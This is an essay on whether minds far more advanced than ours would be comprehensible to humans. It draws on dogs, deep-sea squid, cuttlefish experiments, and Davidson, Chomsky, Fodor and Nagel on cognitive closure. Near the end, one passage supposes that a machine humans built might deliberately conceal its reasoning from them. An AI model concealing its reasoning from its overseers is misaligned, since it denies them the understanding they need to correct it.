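# Would more advanced minds be comprehensible to us? The deep-sea squid analogy and the idea of a comprehensibility threshold

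## What it means to understand another mind

Philosophers, computer scientists and writers about the future have argued for decades over whether humans could understand a mind far more capable than their own. Such a mind might be a machine, a heavily altered human or a visitor from elsewhere. It is often called a *superintelligence*, meaning a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. Exceeding humans in one field is not enough. Bats already beat people at reading sonar and chess programs beat them at chess, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom noted in a 2014 passage that appears in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, but neither could replace humans in every field. *Posthuman*, the usual term in the debate of the 1990s, means a successor to present humans, altered or built, whose abilities far exceed ours. Neither definition settles whether humans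 could understand such a mind.

People who expect more advanced minds to be incomprehensible to us usually reason from animals. A squid that meets a submarine has no concept of a navy, and humans may be in the squid's position. Others reply that humans, because they have language, mathematics and science, have already passed the threshold beyond which they can, in principle, understand anything. The two sides often mean different things by "understand".

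### A dog and its owner's job

Suppose a dog lives with a woman who leaves for work at eight each morning and returns at six. The dog understands much of this routine. In *Impact of Changes in Time Left Alone on Separation-Related Behaviour*, a study of British pet dogs, owners described dogs that watched from the window as they left, tried to squeeze out through the door with them, or had become reluctant to go to the kitchen or crate where they would be left. These dogs seem to recognize the signs that their owner is about to leave. But the dog has no concept of employment, and so none of a salary, a manager or a mortgage.

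One may know three things about an agent: *what* it does or aims at, *how* it succeeds, and *why* it wants the result. A dog knows that its owner goes out, comes back and produces food. It does not know that she earns wages and uses a bank card to buy the food at a shop, or why she keeps going to the office on days when she would plainly rather stay at home.

Humans, too, can know what another person is doing without knowing how, or without knowing why. A patient knows what the surgeon is trying to do and why, but has only a vague idea of how. Someone watching a neighbour dig a trench can see what he is doing and how, without knowing whether the trench is for a drain or a hedge. Understanding of the "what" can also be partial. When a dog's owner leaves for work at eight o'clock, the dog can understand that she is leaving the house, but not that she is going to work.

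Dogs may understand a little of why people act as they do. In *Dogs distinguish human intentional and unintentional action*, Schünemann, Keller and colleagues (2021) had an experimenter feed 51 dogs through a gap in a transparent partition and then stop. Sometimes she pulled the food back on purpose, sometimes she fumbled and dropped it, and sometimes something blocked the gap. The food always ended up on the floor on her side, where the dogs could walk round to it. They waited longest before doing so when she had withheld it deliberately. On average, a dog spent 43% of its total waiting time in that condition, compared with 32% when she was clumsy and 25% when the gap was blocked.

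Völter, Lonardo and colleagues (2023), in *Unwilling or unable?*, pointed out two problems with this test. Pet dogs often get to eat what people drop, and the experimenter had also said "ha-ha!", "oops!" or "oh!" depending on the condition. They registered their predictions in advance and repeated the test in two experiments, with a silent, masked experimenter and the food out of reach. The difference held across 96 dogs, which were more impatient with a teasing human than with an incapable one. However, the dogs showed no measurable preference between the experimenters afterwards. It remains unclear whether dogs read an intention or have learned which movements tend to come before food.

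Either way, the intention concerns the present moment. Schünemann and colleagues contrast "I'm walking the dog now" with "I will walk the dog tomorrow", and note that some researchers doubt whether animals form plans of the second sort, let alone ascribe them to others. Having a job involves plans that extend much further than tomorrow. The owner gets up on a wet Tuesday because of a contract she signed two years ago and a payment due at the end of the month.

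### Predicting, describing, following and reasoning alike

Knowledge of an agent also varies in depth. An observer may be able to predict the agent's behavior, describe the agent, follow its reasoning, or reason as it does.

Prediction is the least demanding kind of understanding. An animal's expectations only have to be correct, in whatever terms the animal has. Finney (1998), in *Singularity*, a message to an email list that was discussing posthumans, gave the example of a butterfly. It avoids large animals, including humans, and since some humans do want to catch it, its avoidance amounts to a successful model of people, even though nothing in the model corresponds to "person". The dog at the window knows more about people than the butterfly does, but it too predicts the behavior of someone it could not describe.

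Describing an agent means saying truly what it is doing, and a person can do that while understanding very little of it. An eight-year-old may correctly report that her father is restructuring a company's debt because he told her so, but be unable to say what would change if interest rates rose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives a simpler example from the philosopher Bradford Skow. A person can know that litmus paper turned red because somebody dipped it in acid, but still not understand why it turned red if they have no idea how acid does that. Other philosophers find this too strict. People say they understand why their eyes water when they chop onions, though few could name the mechanism. Perhaps understanding comes in degrees, and these people understand a little.

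Strevens (2024) argues in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding* that understanding requires grasping a correct explanation, not just possessing one. He takes grasp to be roughly the ability to recognise instances of the things the explanation mentions. Several philosophers surveyed in the Stanford Encyclopedia look instead to what a person can do with the explanation. A mechanic who understands engines can cope with one she has never seen, because she can work out how changing one part will affect the others. On either account, the child who can only repeat her father's sentence does not follow his reasoning.

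A person can follow an argument without being able to picture what it describes. Mathematicians can derive the number of faces and edges of a tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube, though it is doubtful that any of them can visualize one. *The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020) gives this example and also illustrates the step from following someone's reasoning to reasoning as they do. A beginner in quantum mechanics has to trust the mathematics and calculate carefully to get even trivial results. An expert often knows roughly what the answer should be before calculating, and senses that a wrong conclusion is wrong without always being able to say how. Like most readers of a hard proof, the beginner can follow the expert's written work but could not have produced it and would not know where to go next.

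Some thinkers have held that understanding people requires seeing the world as they do. The British philosopher R. G. Collingwood thought that historians have to re-enact the thoughts of the dead. On this view, a psychologist could chart exactly how Abraham Lincoln's beliefs, hopes and fears depended on one another and still miss how the world looked to him. Critics replied that people too easily project their own concerns onto someone else and call the result insight. That danger is presumably greater the more the two minds differ.

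The four abilities do not build strictly on one another. A friend may follow every step of a gambler's reasoning afterwards without having predicted his bet. People can also predict what a mind will do without being able to describe it, describe it without following its reasoning, and follow its reasoning without being able to reason the same way. Someone who claims that humans "could not understand" a superintelligence may be denying any one of the four abilities.

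We can also be wrong about another mind. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, distinguish whether a theory fits the world from whether a mind grasps it. All four combinations are possible. Physicists can use quantum mechanics to describe particles accurately and perhaps never find it intelligible. The reverse case, a theory that is easy to grasp but false, is more misleading. Ptolemy's earth-centred astronomy is an example. Suppose the dog thought its owner was out hunting all day. This theory would fit her regular hours, her tiredness in the evening and the meat in her bag. It would predict her behaviour very well while being wrong about nearly everything she does between eight and six.

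### Lack of evidence, resource limits and closure

A mind may fail to understand something because the evidence is missing or does not exist, rather than because of any limit in the mind itself. A dog that has never left a city flat knows nothing of sheep, however clever it is. Humans cannot observe anything beyond the edge of the visible universe, and Vlerick and Boudry remark that no other being in our place could either, whatever its faculties. If some physical processes are truly random, even a godlike mind could not predict their outcomes with certainty.

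A *resource limit* is a failure that more time, memory or helpers would remove. Hardly anybody can multiply two forty-digit numbers in their head, but most adults could do it in an afternoon with a pencil and paper, without learning any new concepts.

The philosopher Colin McGinn introduced the term *cognitive closure* for the condition of a mind whose make-up prevents it from ever forming the concepts or theories that some subject requires. A dog's inability to understand its owner's job is a plausible example. The dog has watched her leave for work every morning for ten years, and even if she took it to the office every day, nobody would expect it to form the idea of a salary. Vlerick and Boudry explain that closure is a strong claim. It requires that the obstacle lie in the mind rather than in its circumstances, that it hold in principle, and that it be complete, so that no true theory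 of the subject is within reach.

These failures can look identical from the outside. We can test for missing evidence by supplying it, and for a resource limit by supplying time and tools. No such test can establish closure, because closure means that every future attempt would fail too. People might fail to solve a problem for a thousand years and then solve it in the next century. In practice, though, a resource limit can be as final as closure. If it took ten thousand years of reading to follow one plan of a superintelligence, no present human would ever follow it, even though nothing in the human brain ruled it out. Boudry and colleagues expect that if science does reach its limits, it will feel more like sinking gradually into a swamp than like hitting a wall, because each advance will take more effort than the last, with no definite point at which the next becomes impossible.

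### One head or many

Most human knowledge is spread across many people. Boudry and colleagues think that probably no single scientist understands every detail behind the discovery of the Higgs boson, a particle whose detection took enormous machines and large teams, but that the scientific community does. Tools also extend what we can understand. Instruments turn ultraviolet light and radio waves into signals we can see or hear, writing extends memory, and mathematical models on computers let us track the climate, which no unaided brain could do.

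They imagine extraterrestrial anthropologists who visit the earth 40,000 years ago and write a report on its most intelligent ape. The visitors note that these apes evolved among medium-sized objects moving at low speeds, and conclude that they will never understand curved space-time unless their biology changes. Human biology has not changed significantly since then, but humans have worked out curved space-time. The visitors considered only bare brains, and mistook a lack of notation, instruments and colleagues for a biological limit.

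The story shows only that an observer can wrongly conclude that a mind is incapable of understanding something, which does not make all such conclusions wrong. Writing and mathematics also help only creatures that can use them, so a library would not help a dog understand more.

Philosophers also disagree about whether a community understands in the same sense as a person. Daniel Dennett, whom Boudry and colleagues follow here, thought it a mere prejudice that understanding has to be in individual heads. Linda Zagzebski holds that nobody can inherit understanding from someone else and that each person has to grasp a thing first hand. If she is right, a laboratory of a thousand people might predict and describe something correctly without any of them understanding it as a whole. So anyone who claims that "humans" could understand a superintelligence needs to specify whether they mean one well-educated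 person or a civilisation working over several centuries.

### Levels of reality

The dog has trouble understanding its owner's job because it lacks many interdependent concepts, not just a single fact. Understanding a salary, for example, requires some idea of money, of an employer and of an agreement that will still bind both sides next month. Employment is one of many examples in human life of a *level of reality*, a domain of things and regularities that can be described only with its own concepts.

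An observer who has the concepts of wood, distance and hands but has never heard of games could record every movement in a chess game to the millimetre, yet nothing in her record would correspond to checkmate. If the players had played the same game by post, or aloud without pieces, her records of those games would have nothing in common with this one. A rook that stopped one square short would barely change her record, but it could turn a won game into a lost one. She could not state even a simple and reliable regularity such as "players protect their kings".

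Somebody who knows only about walking could predict some of what happens in a bank run without understanding it. He would see people leave their houses, line up at one building and walk away with paper in their pockets. He could measure their speed and explain their routes by the layout of the streets. After watching on Monday, he might even predict a longer line on Tuesday. But the people are there because the bank keeps only part of its depositors' money in cash, and each of them fears that the others will get to it first. If the government announced that it would guarantee all deposits, the line would disappear, and he would have no idea why. His predictions had worked, but he couldn't tell which changes in the world would make them fail, as a mechanic can with an engine.

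Anthropologists and philosophers of social science have encountered a milder version of this problem between human cultures. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports the view that identifying what looks like voting or praying in another culture requires using that culture's own categories. The philosopher Peter Winch added that these concepts are interconnected, so making sense of a medieval knight's prayers may also require understanding his notions of honour and salvation. The problem is milder among humans because outsiders do manage to learn such concepts, whereas a dog, as far as anyone can tell, never will.

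None of this requires chess or banking to be made of anything beyond wood, people and their thoughts. A complete physical record of the town may well include the bank run, but the observer who knows only about walking would still need the concept of a deposit to find it there.

### The two questions

One question about minds more advanced than ours is what a weaker mind could correctly say about a stronger one. A dog understands some of what its owner does, perhaps a little of why, and almost nothing of how, all in terms of comings, goings and food. A human observing a superintelligence would not necessarily do as badly, but might not do much better if most of what went on took place at a level for which humans have no concepts.

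The other question is whether there is a *comprehensibility threshold*, a level of mental ability above which a mind can, given enough time and aids, understand anything that any other mind can. Some people hold that there is only one such level, a *unique threshold*, and that humans are above it. One argument for this starts from the fact that any general-purpose computer can, with enough time and memory, carry out any computation that any other can. The dispute over the threshold is about closure alone, because the definition sets resource limits aside and missing evidence limits every mind, however able.

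The answer to one question doesn't determine the answer to the other. Someone may believe that humans have passed the only threshold and that a superintelligence would still do far more than humanity could keep up with. Someone else may think that further thresholds lie ahead but expect humans to be right about a good part of what such a mind is doing, as the dog is right about what happens at six o'clock.

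## The deep-sea squid analogy

A squid living several hundred metres down has less chance to learn about people than a dog, which shares a house with its owner and can watch her for years. When a submarine passes, the squid may register a large shape, a low noise and a push of water, and it may get out of the way. It has no concept of a navy or a research grant, and it doesn't know the basic facts that any explanation of the submarine would have to start from, such as that there is dry land above the water and that the animals living there build things. As far as anyone can tell, the squid does not notice that anything is missing from its understanding.

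According to the analogy, far more advanced minds may be as incomprehensible to us as the people in the submarine are to the squid. We might see such minds act and describe their movements accurately, but have no concepts for the level of reality where their reasons lie. Writers have made similar comparisons with butterflies, ants and nine-year-old children. The squid is an extreme case because it lacks both the evidence and the concepts it would need to understand the people, and a lack of evidence supports quite different conclusions about us than a lack of concepts does.

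### A giant squid and a research submersible

In July 2012 an expedition spent six weeks off Japan's Ogasawara islands trying to film a live giant squid in its natural habitat. The team first recorded one with a camera left hanging about 700 metres down, and later saw one up close from a submersible, according to Scientific American's *Live Giant Squid Filmed in Deep Ocean [Video]*. The submersible carried red lights and a lure that imitated a glowing jellyfish, as Robinson, Johnsen and colleagues (2021) report in *Studying the swift, smart, and shy*.

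The squid could have sensed much of this. Giant squid live where almost no sunlight reaches, and most of the light comes from glowing animals. *Mismatch between the eye and the optic lobe in the giant squid* cites an analysis suggesting that their enormous eyes help them detect predators from far away. Squid can also hear low-frequency sound, and Robinson and colleagues suspect that many of them notice the noise and lights of research vehicles and leave before any camera picks them up. At close range, a squid could also feel the water move. *Multiple observations of Bigfin Squid (Magnapinna sp.) in the Great Australian Bight* describes how the thrusters of a remotely operated vehicle caught a bigfin squid at 3,056 metres in 2017 and sent it spinning out of view.

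The squid could probably also have judged how dangerous the submersible was. *The Case for Octopus Consciousness* describes how squid and their relatives sort predators by the threat they pose, and hide, put on a display or flee accordingly. So if a giant squid could talk, it might accurately report that something larger than itself had arrived, hummed, and not given chase.

Other things the squid said would be false. The lure copies the pinwheel of light that a deep-sea jellyfish gives off, apparently when another animal attacks it. Large squid do not seem to eat jellyfish, but the light can lead a predator to the attacker, which may be good to eat. In 2004 a large squid of uncertain species rushed at the lure within 86 seconds of it first lighting up. In 2019 an uncrewed camera platform in the Gulf of Mexico recorded a giant squid stalking it at a depth of 759 metres for at least six minutes,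 moving its arms up and down in time with the bobbing platform. The squid ignored the fish bait, struck the lure, held on briefly and jetted away. By then it could have reported correctly that the lure was not food, but not that somebody had built the light to attract squid.

The humans understood the squid's reasons well enough to fake one, but the squid, which encountered only their vehicle, had no comparable grasp of theirs. The pilot of a submersible may be trying to hold it steady because a biologist wants to see how the animal behaves when nothing disturbs it. The biologist is there because two broadcasters, Japan's NHK and the American Discovery Channel, paid for the expedition. In the Gulf of Mexico, the money came from a government ocean agency. Benjamin Burford, who has studied squid off California, describes the human side of a dive in *Using robots to watch squid talk*. Pilots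 and scientists sit together in a dark control room, talking constantly with the crew on the bridge, while currents at different depths pull the ship, the cable and the vehicle in different directions. A private foundation helps pay for the work.

The red lights show how a mind can miss something without any sign that it has. Many deep-sea squid have only one visual pigment, which responds to blue light, so the researchers used red light at a wavelength of about 680 nanometres. This was bright enough for the camera, but the squid probably saw only darkness apart from the lure, and nothing about that darkness would have suggested a missing colour. In the analogy, missing concepts work the same way, so a squid without the concept of a broadcaster does not notice a gap where the broadcaster should be.

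### What kind of mind a squid has

The comparison is interesting only if a squid can think to some degree and still can't understand research grants. If squid were just bundles of reflexes, we could learn no more about ourselves from their ignorance of grants than from a stone's.

Most of the evidence comes from cuttlefish, relatives of squid that do well in tanks. In *Cuttlefish exert self-control in a delay of gratification task*, Schnell, Boeckle and colleagues (2021) adapted a test of children's willpower for them. Each of six cuttlefish faced two transparent chambers. One held a piece of king prawn that it could eat at once. The other held a live grass shrimp, which it preferred but could have only if it waited and left the prawn alone. The delay started at ten seconds and rose in steps of ten. All six waited for the shrimp, for a maximum of 50 to 130 seconds depending on the animal.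 The Conversation's *Clever cuttlefish show advanced self-control like chimps and crows*, written by one of the researchers, compares this with the waits of chimpanzees, crows and parrots.

The same cuttlefish had to learn that one of two coloured markers meant food, and then that the other did. The animals that learned faster also waited longer. But with only six subjects, one unusual animal could account for much of that correlation, and the University of Cambridge's *Cuttlefish show their intelligence by snubbing sub-standard snacks* mentions two further cuttlefish that refused to take part. Learning tests of this kind are also easy to get wrong. Bublitz, Weinhold and colleagues (2017), in *Reconsideration of Serial Visual Reversal Learning in Octopus*, warned that earlier octopus experiments had used strong punishment, or extra training after each switch, or might have let the animals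 pick up cues from the experimenter.

In another experiment, reported in *Cuttlefish retrieve whether they smelt or saw a previously encountered item*, researchers trained cuttlefish to choose a panel according to whether they had seen or smelt a fish, a crab or a shrimp. They then presented a new item and tested the animals three hours later. All five cuttlefish chose the correct panel. This suggests that they remember something about how information reached them, though not that they think about their own senses.

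Deep-sea squid are much harder to study. Burford and Bruce Robison, of the Monterey Bay Aquarium Research Institute (MBARI), used video from over two dozen dives to study Humboldt squid hunting at depths of 266 to 838 metres. They identified 28 patterns of light and dark on the animals' skin, according to New Zealand Geographic. The squid used their feeding postures both alone and in company, but showed particular colour patterns mostly when interacting in groups. In MBARI's *Deciphering the visual language of Humboldt squid*, the researchers guess that a half-light, half-dark pattern might warn other squid that the animal is about to grab a fish. Some patterns came in sequences, so one might modify the meaning of another, roughly as words do in a sentence, but there were too few examples to work out what any sequence meant. The researchers also think that the squid's bodies glow and light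 the patterns from behind, though the cameras were not sensitive enough to show this.

The experiments show that these animals can learn, remember and wait, and the video suggests that they may signal to one another. Neither shows the limits of those abilities, and nobody has run a comparable test on a giant squid. Robison told Live Science, in *'Very novel and very puzzling'*, that people see deep-sea squid only when the squid want them to, "or when they just don't care". It seems safe to say that no squid has the concept of a research grant, but we infer this from what a grant presupposes, such as money and written agreements, rather than from any experiment.

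### From the squid to ourselves

The squid is an illustration. To reach a conclusion about humans, one needs an argument along these lines:

1. Every other kind of mind we know is blind to some levels of reality that more capable minds handle.
2. Blindness to a level does not announce itself. The mind's picture of the world seems complete to it.
3. Humans are one more kind of mind.
4. So there are probably levels of reality that are closed to us and that a more capable mind could handle.

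This argument is inductive, so its conclusion could be false even if its premises were true. The claim about unannounced blindness only answers the objection that we would have noticed closed levels if they existed. Unlike the other two claims, it gives no reason to believe that they exist.

### Are all other minds blind to something?

The claim that less capable minds cannot understand what more capable ones can assumes that minds can be ranked. Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, argues on his site The Technium that this ranking is a myth left over from the old ladder of nature, which put fish near the bottom and humans at the top. He prefers a diagram by the biologist David Hillis, who used DNA to draw living species as a disk spreading outward from a common origin. In this view, squid have been evolving for as long as humans, in a different direction, so they are not an earlier stage of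 humans, and there is no higher rank for a superintelligence to occupy.

Kelly is surely right about evolution, but the argument doesn't require ranking all minds on a ladder. It only needs pairs of minds in which one can think at a level that the other cannot, and such pairs exist whatever shape the tree of life has. Bats are better than people at interpreting sonar, for example, but people can explain how sonar works, while bats cannot explain human inventions such as mortgages.

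In nearly every pair of species where we can be confident that one understands things the other cannot, the one that understands more is human. Dogs may handle some level of reality that squid cannot, since dogs pay attention to what people are about to do, but it would be hard to prove that no squid ever could. The evidence is mostly a long list of animals that do not understand things humans understand, which is also what we would expect if there were a unique threshold with humans above it and every other animal below.

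Suppose a person had only ever examined water below its freezing point. She would have found it solid at minus forty, minus twenty and minus one, and might conclude that it is also solid at plus ten. Her observations are correct and her induction is ordinary, but all her samples came from one side of a threshold. If humans have crossed a threshold of understanding, the squid, the dog and the bat are all below that threshold, so generalizing from them to humans could be the same mistake. The comparison also counts against being sure that humans have crossed the only threshold. Someone who had just watched ice melt for the first time would have no grounds for ruling out a second change, such as water boiling at a hundred degrees.

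So the list of blind animals does not by itself favour either side. The induction would be stronger if researchers could show a series of steps among other animals, each able to understand things the one below cannot, because humans would then look like the latest step. Separate evidence bears on how wide the gap between humans and other animals is and whether it has steps.

### Would we notice?

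If blindness to a level of reality never produces any sign, then our failure to notice anything missing is not evidence either way. Suppose someone gives even odds that there is a level of reality we cannot comprehend. If she thinks we would see no sign of such a level even if it existed, seeing none should leave her estimate at one half. If she thinks we would have had a 50% chance of noticing a sign, seeing none should lower her estimate to one third.

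The silence may be less complete for humans than it seems to be for the squid, because something we have no concept for can still affect things we do have concepts for. A squid that could keep records would find over the years that large humming objects appeared in some months and not in others, that they returned to the same few places, and that neither the tides nor the supply of prey explained this. Cruise schedules and funding rounds cause the pattern. The squid could not work that out, but it would have good reason to think that the pattern had a cause.

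People keep records of this kind, and they have often found that something was missing before they knew what it was. In the nineteenth century, astronomers measured a small drift in Mercury's orbit that did not match the figure predicted by Newton's theory. They had no concept of curved space-time and suspected an undiscovered planet. It took decades and a new theory to explain the drift.

How far this helps depends on how the hidden level affects ours. If its effects are regular and measurable, careful observers should eventually find anomalies. But its effects might look random to us, or we might be able to explain them well enough in our own terms. The dog that thinks its owner is out hunting has a theory that covers everything it observes, so no anomaly prompts it to look further. The claim that we get no sign of what we are blind to is therefore too strong as a general rule about humans,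 but it may well hold in some cases.

### One more kind of mind?

Biologically, humans are clearly one more kind of mind. Their brains are made of the same sorts of cells as other mammals' brains and evolved by the same process. But the argument works only if humans are also like other animals in whatever determines what a mind can come to understand.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Why do people think humans are stupid* denies that humans are stupid. He concedes that we may be the dumbest universal learners, but says we are still universal learners, and he expects no further abrupt change like the step to universal learning. He adds that people today are no smarter than the builders of the pyramids, who were barely smart enough to build a civilisation. This last point is attractive because, if intelligence increased slowly, the first species capable of civilisation would presumably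 be only just capable of it.

But a species could be only just able to build a civilisation without being able to understand everything. The commenter's point about the pyramids is equally consistent with humans having barely passed one threshold and being nowhere near the next. His conclusion requires human learning to be literally universal, which is the issue in dispute. An independent argument for that claim would defeat the induction from squid, because it would show that humans are not just one more kind of mind in the relevant sense. Without such an argument, his confidence is no better supported than that of someone who expects closed levels.

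### Levels that minds make

The conclusion also depends on reality having levels beyond those we can understand. Even if human minds are limited, there may be no such levels, in which case a far more capable mind would know the same world that we do, faster and in more detail.

Most of what a squid cannot understand about a submersible did not exist until humans made it. Humans created money, employment and science funding, and these now affect what happens to squid. A population of more advanced minds would presumably make arrangements of its own, and some of these might be as hard for us to grasp as a grant is for a squid. This could happen even if nature itself contained nothing beyond our understanding.

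The analogy is therefore more convincing about the purposes and institutions of advanced minds than about the laws of nature. A person could consistently think that human physicists will one day have a complete theory of matter and that a society of superintelligences would still mystify them. Their failure to understand it could be due to closure or only to a resource limit, since outsiders do learn unfamiliar human institutions given time.

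### What humans have and squid lack

The obvious objection to the analogy is that humans are not much like squid. Humboldt squid may signal to one another, perhaps even in ordered sequences, but the meanings researchers have suggested concern the next few seconds of a hunt. Humans can talk about last century and things that do not exist. They can also write down what they learn, while a cuttlefish lives for about two years and leaves no record for its offspring. And humans build instruments to detect light they cannot see, while the squid had no way to detect the red light used to film it.

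Humans can also ask questions. The people in the submersible had no way to tell the squid what they were doing, but a superintelligence that wanted to explain itself to us could at least use our language, and we could ask it to go over the difficult parts again. Humans also wonder what they might be missing, and nothing known about squid suggests that they do.

A defender of the analogy can answer that these are the advantages a human would think of. A squid listing its advantages over a jellyfish might mention its eyes, quick arms and changeable skin, and conclude that it had everything a mind could need. It would not think to list language and writing as things it lacked, because it has no idea of them. A more advanced mind might likewise list things we lack that we would not recognise. We can imagine having a better memory or sharing thoughts directly, but those are extensions of what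 we already have.

This answer shows that our list of advantages cannot prove that we have everything that matters. But anyone could give the same answer to any mind, including one that did understand everything, so it is not evidence that we lack something. The human advantages, by contrast, are real and have produced results.

Wondering is a weaker advantage than the others, because suspecting a gap does not fill it. Someone who overhears a conversation in a foreign language knows that people are saying things she does not understand, which is more than a squid would know. That knowledge is useful because she can act on it, by finding an interpreter or learning the language. If a level were truly closed to humans, we could take no such step, and would know only that something was probably there.

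Part of the squid's ignorance also comes from isolation. Burford told New Zealand Geographic that Humboldt squid never touch a hard surface in their lives and "don't know what a wall is." In a tank they swim into the sides until they die. This may reflect a lack of experience rather than an inability to grasp the concept, since cuttlefish live in tanks without trouble. If a baby squid could grow up near a wall, it might well learn about walls. But exposure wouldn't teach it about research grants, just as a dog doesn't learn about salaries by spending time in an office. Live Science's *Rare 'Flasher' Squid Caught on Video* reports that in 2015 a deep-sea squid near Hawaii attached itself to a government research vehicle for several minutes, presumably without learning anything about the government.

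A cuttlefish named Franklin is a better test case than any wild squid because she lives in a laboratory and sees scientists every day. A researcher writes in The Conversation that Franklin often squirts her with water in the morning, when she comes to run experiments, but never in the evening, when she comes only to bring dinner. The researcher jokes that this is Franklin's way of declining to participate. Whatever the reason, Franklin seems to tell the two kinds of visit apart. She has far more evidence about scientists than a giant squid will ever have, and it has made her better at predicting what they will do. But as far as anyone can tell, she still has no idea what an experiment is for.

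Franklin's situation also resembles that of humans facing a machine they had built. They would have its design, records of its behaviour and as many hours with it as they liked, rather than a single meeting in the dark, so a lack of evidence would be a poor explanation for any failure to understand it. If they still could not say why it acted as it did, the cause would have to be a resource limit, closure or deliberate concealment by the machine. Concealment has a precedent in the deep sea, where people chose a light that the squid could not see.

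## Philosophers on questions closed to human minds

Nobody could explain a research grant to a squid, because squid have no language. Between 1973 and 1989, several philosophers argued over how much difference having language makes to what humans can understand. Donald Davidson thought that we could never have good grounds for believing in a mind whose thoughts we couldn't put into our own words. Noam Chomsky, Jerry Fodor, Thomas Nagel and Colin McGinn thought that some truths may be permanently beyond human understanding, and McGinn believed he had identified one.

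### Davidson on untranslatable languages

Philosophers and anthropologists often say that people organise their experience with a *conceptual scheme*, a system of concepts, and that two groups' schemes can differ so much that the beliefs of one group have no counterpart in the other. The claim that a superintelligence would think in concepts closed to us is of this kind. Davidson (1973), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argued that nobody can make good sense of such claims.

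Davidson began by tying conceptual schemes to languages. If one person's sentences translate into another's, the two share a scheme, so a completely alien scheme would need a language that we could not translate at all. Davidson believed that any evidence that we could not translate some noises would also be evidence that they were not speech. He wanted to argue for this rather than assume it, because assuming it would simply make translatability part of the definition of a language.

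Speaking involves having quite specific beliefs and intentions. In Davidson's example, someone who asserts that perseverance keeps honor bright must at least present himself as believing it. It is hard to see how we could credit him with so particular a belief unless we could translate his words.

Someone might try to get to an alien language in stages. Suppose we can translate Saturnian and the Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. Davidson asked how we would know that a Saturnian was translating. If he told us so, we would have to wonder whether we had translated his Saturnian correctly.

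The defender of alien schemes might instead say that Plutonian is a language because it fits the world, or fits experience, whether or not we can translate it. Davidson replied that a theory that fits all possible evidence is just a true theory. An alien scheme would then be one that is largely true but that we cannot translate, which makes sense only if we understand truth independently of translation. He thought we do not, and relied here on the logician Alfred Tarski. By Tarski's test, a theory of truth for German has to yield statements such as:

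"Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white.

The left side names a German sentence and the right side translates it. If nobody could translate a Plutonian sentence, we would have nothing to write on the right side.

The remaining case is a language we can translate only in part. Suppose you and a friend see a ketch sail past, and he says, "Look at that handsome yawl." If he has good eyesight and a clear view, he probably uses "yawl" differently from you rather than mistaking one kind of boat for the other. You can settle this because you already know most of what he believes and means. With a complete stranger you know neither, and Davidson argued that the only way to start is to assume that she is right about most things and see which translations make her so. He called this *charity* and thought it unavoidable. Any interpretation we complete will therefore show broad agreement,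 so we could never judge that somebody's concepts were radically different from our own.

The argument implies that if we can interpret what a more advanced mind says, that mind agrees with us about most things. If we can't, we have no reason to think that it is saying anything. In either case, nobody could have grounds for claiming that it has thoughts we could never understand.

This conclusion is too strong. A crow that listened to a couple discuss their mortgage for a year would have no grounds for thinking the noises were about interest rates, even though they were. What an observer can recognise depends on the observer as well as on what is there.

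Davidson also mentions in passing that he will neglect asymmetries, cases in which one side can translate the other's language but not the reverse. That is reasonable when comparing human cultures, but a superintelligence is such a case. It might speak perfect English to us and something else to its own kind. If it told us that this was also a language, Davidson would have us ask whether we had understood its English. But if it had already talked sensibly with us about many other subjects, it would be hard to take that doubt seriously.

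He does allow for local failures of translation. One language may have a word with no equivalent in another, and we can make sense of the mismatch because we can translate so much of what surrounds it. So his argument allows for a mind that agrees with us about the weather, chess and the price of copper but has some thoughts we cannot translate. He does not say how much could be untranslatable before the failure stopped being local.

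### Problems, mysteries and fixed minds

Chomsky treated the limits of human understanding as biological. In *Reflections on Language* (1975), as McGinn reports in *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?*, he distinguished *problems*, which human minds can in principle solve, from *mysteries*, which systematically elude them. He wanted a science of our mental faculties that would map both. He suggested that the causes of human behaviour might be a mystery. If he was right about that, we may already be unable to fully explain other people's actions, even though they are not superintelligent.

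Chomsky also suggested that the faculties that make us good at some tasks may make us bad at others. The wiki article *Cognitive closure (philosophy)* attributes to him the idea that a species with a different mental structure might find some of our mysteries trivial. Such a species might also be baffled by things we find easy, so its minds would not have to be superior to ours in general.

Fodor's argument in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) is more general. He thought the mind contains specialised systems, such as those for seeing and for understanding speech, that work largely independently of what the rest of the mind knows. He argued that any mind with a fixed structure can entertain some hypotheses and not others. If the truth about a subject is not among the hypotheses a mind can entertain, no amount of evidence will lead the mind to it. According to Vlerick and Boudry, he called this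 condition epistemic boundedness.

A fixed structure can produce endlessly many things without producing everything. The even numbers, for example, go on for ever but never include seven. So although 26 letters are enough to write any number of books, this does not show that a fixed structure places no limit on human thought. Some fixed structures do leave nothing out. The rule "add one", starting from zero, eventually reaches every whole number. The fixed structure of human minds therefore does not show whether they are closed to anything. Nor does their having specialised systems, since a mind could have these and still combine their results to answer any question.

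### People who never pass the age of nine

Nagel answered Davidson in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He took Davidson to hold that whatever exists must be something we could conceive of, and he classed this view as a form of idealism, the family of theories that make reality depend on minds. Edward (2009), in *Nagel on Conceivability*, explains that the view allows that many real things have never occurred to anyone, and that many people cannot at present conceive of things they could learn about. For example, someone who has never seen snow may be unable to conceive of it falling until a friend shows her some. The view requires only that everything real be within reach of minds like ours. Nagel seems to exclude from "minds like ours" any that are dramatically more or less able than his own, so anything we could understand only after a dramatic improvement in our minds would count as beyond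 us.

Nagel asks us to consider people who permanently have a mental age of nine. They can talk and count, and they know what it is for something to exist or for a sentence to be true. But there are concepts they will never acquire, so there are truths they will never understand, including many in mathematics. The truths that adults know would still be true if everybody were like this and no adult mind had ever existed. If a philosopher among these people said that nothing exists except what people like her could conceive of, she would be wrong, even though nobody alive could explain her mistake to her.

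Nagel then imagines beings whose minds are as far above ours as ours are above those of the nine-year-olds. They might understand things that we never could. Those things may exist even if the beings don't, just as truths of advanced mathematics would exist in a world of nine-year-olds. A review of the book in The New York Review of Books applies the idea to physics, suggesting that we may be unable to grasp the concepts of a more advanced physics, just as a dog cannot understand calculus.

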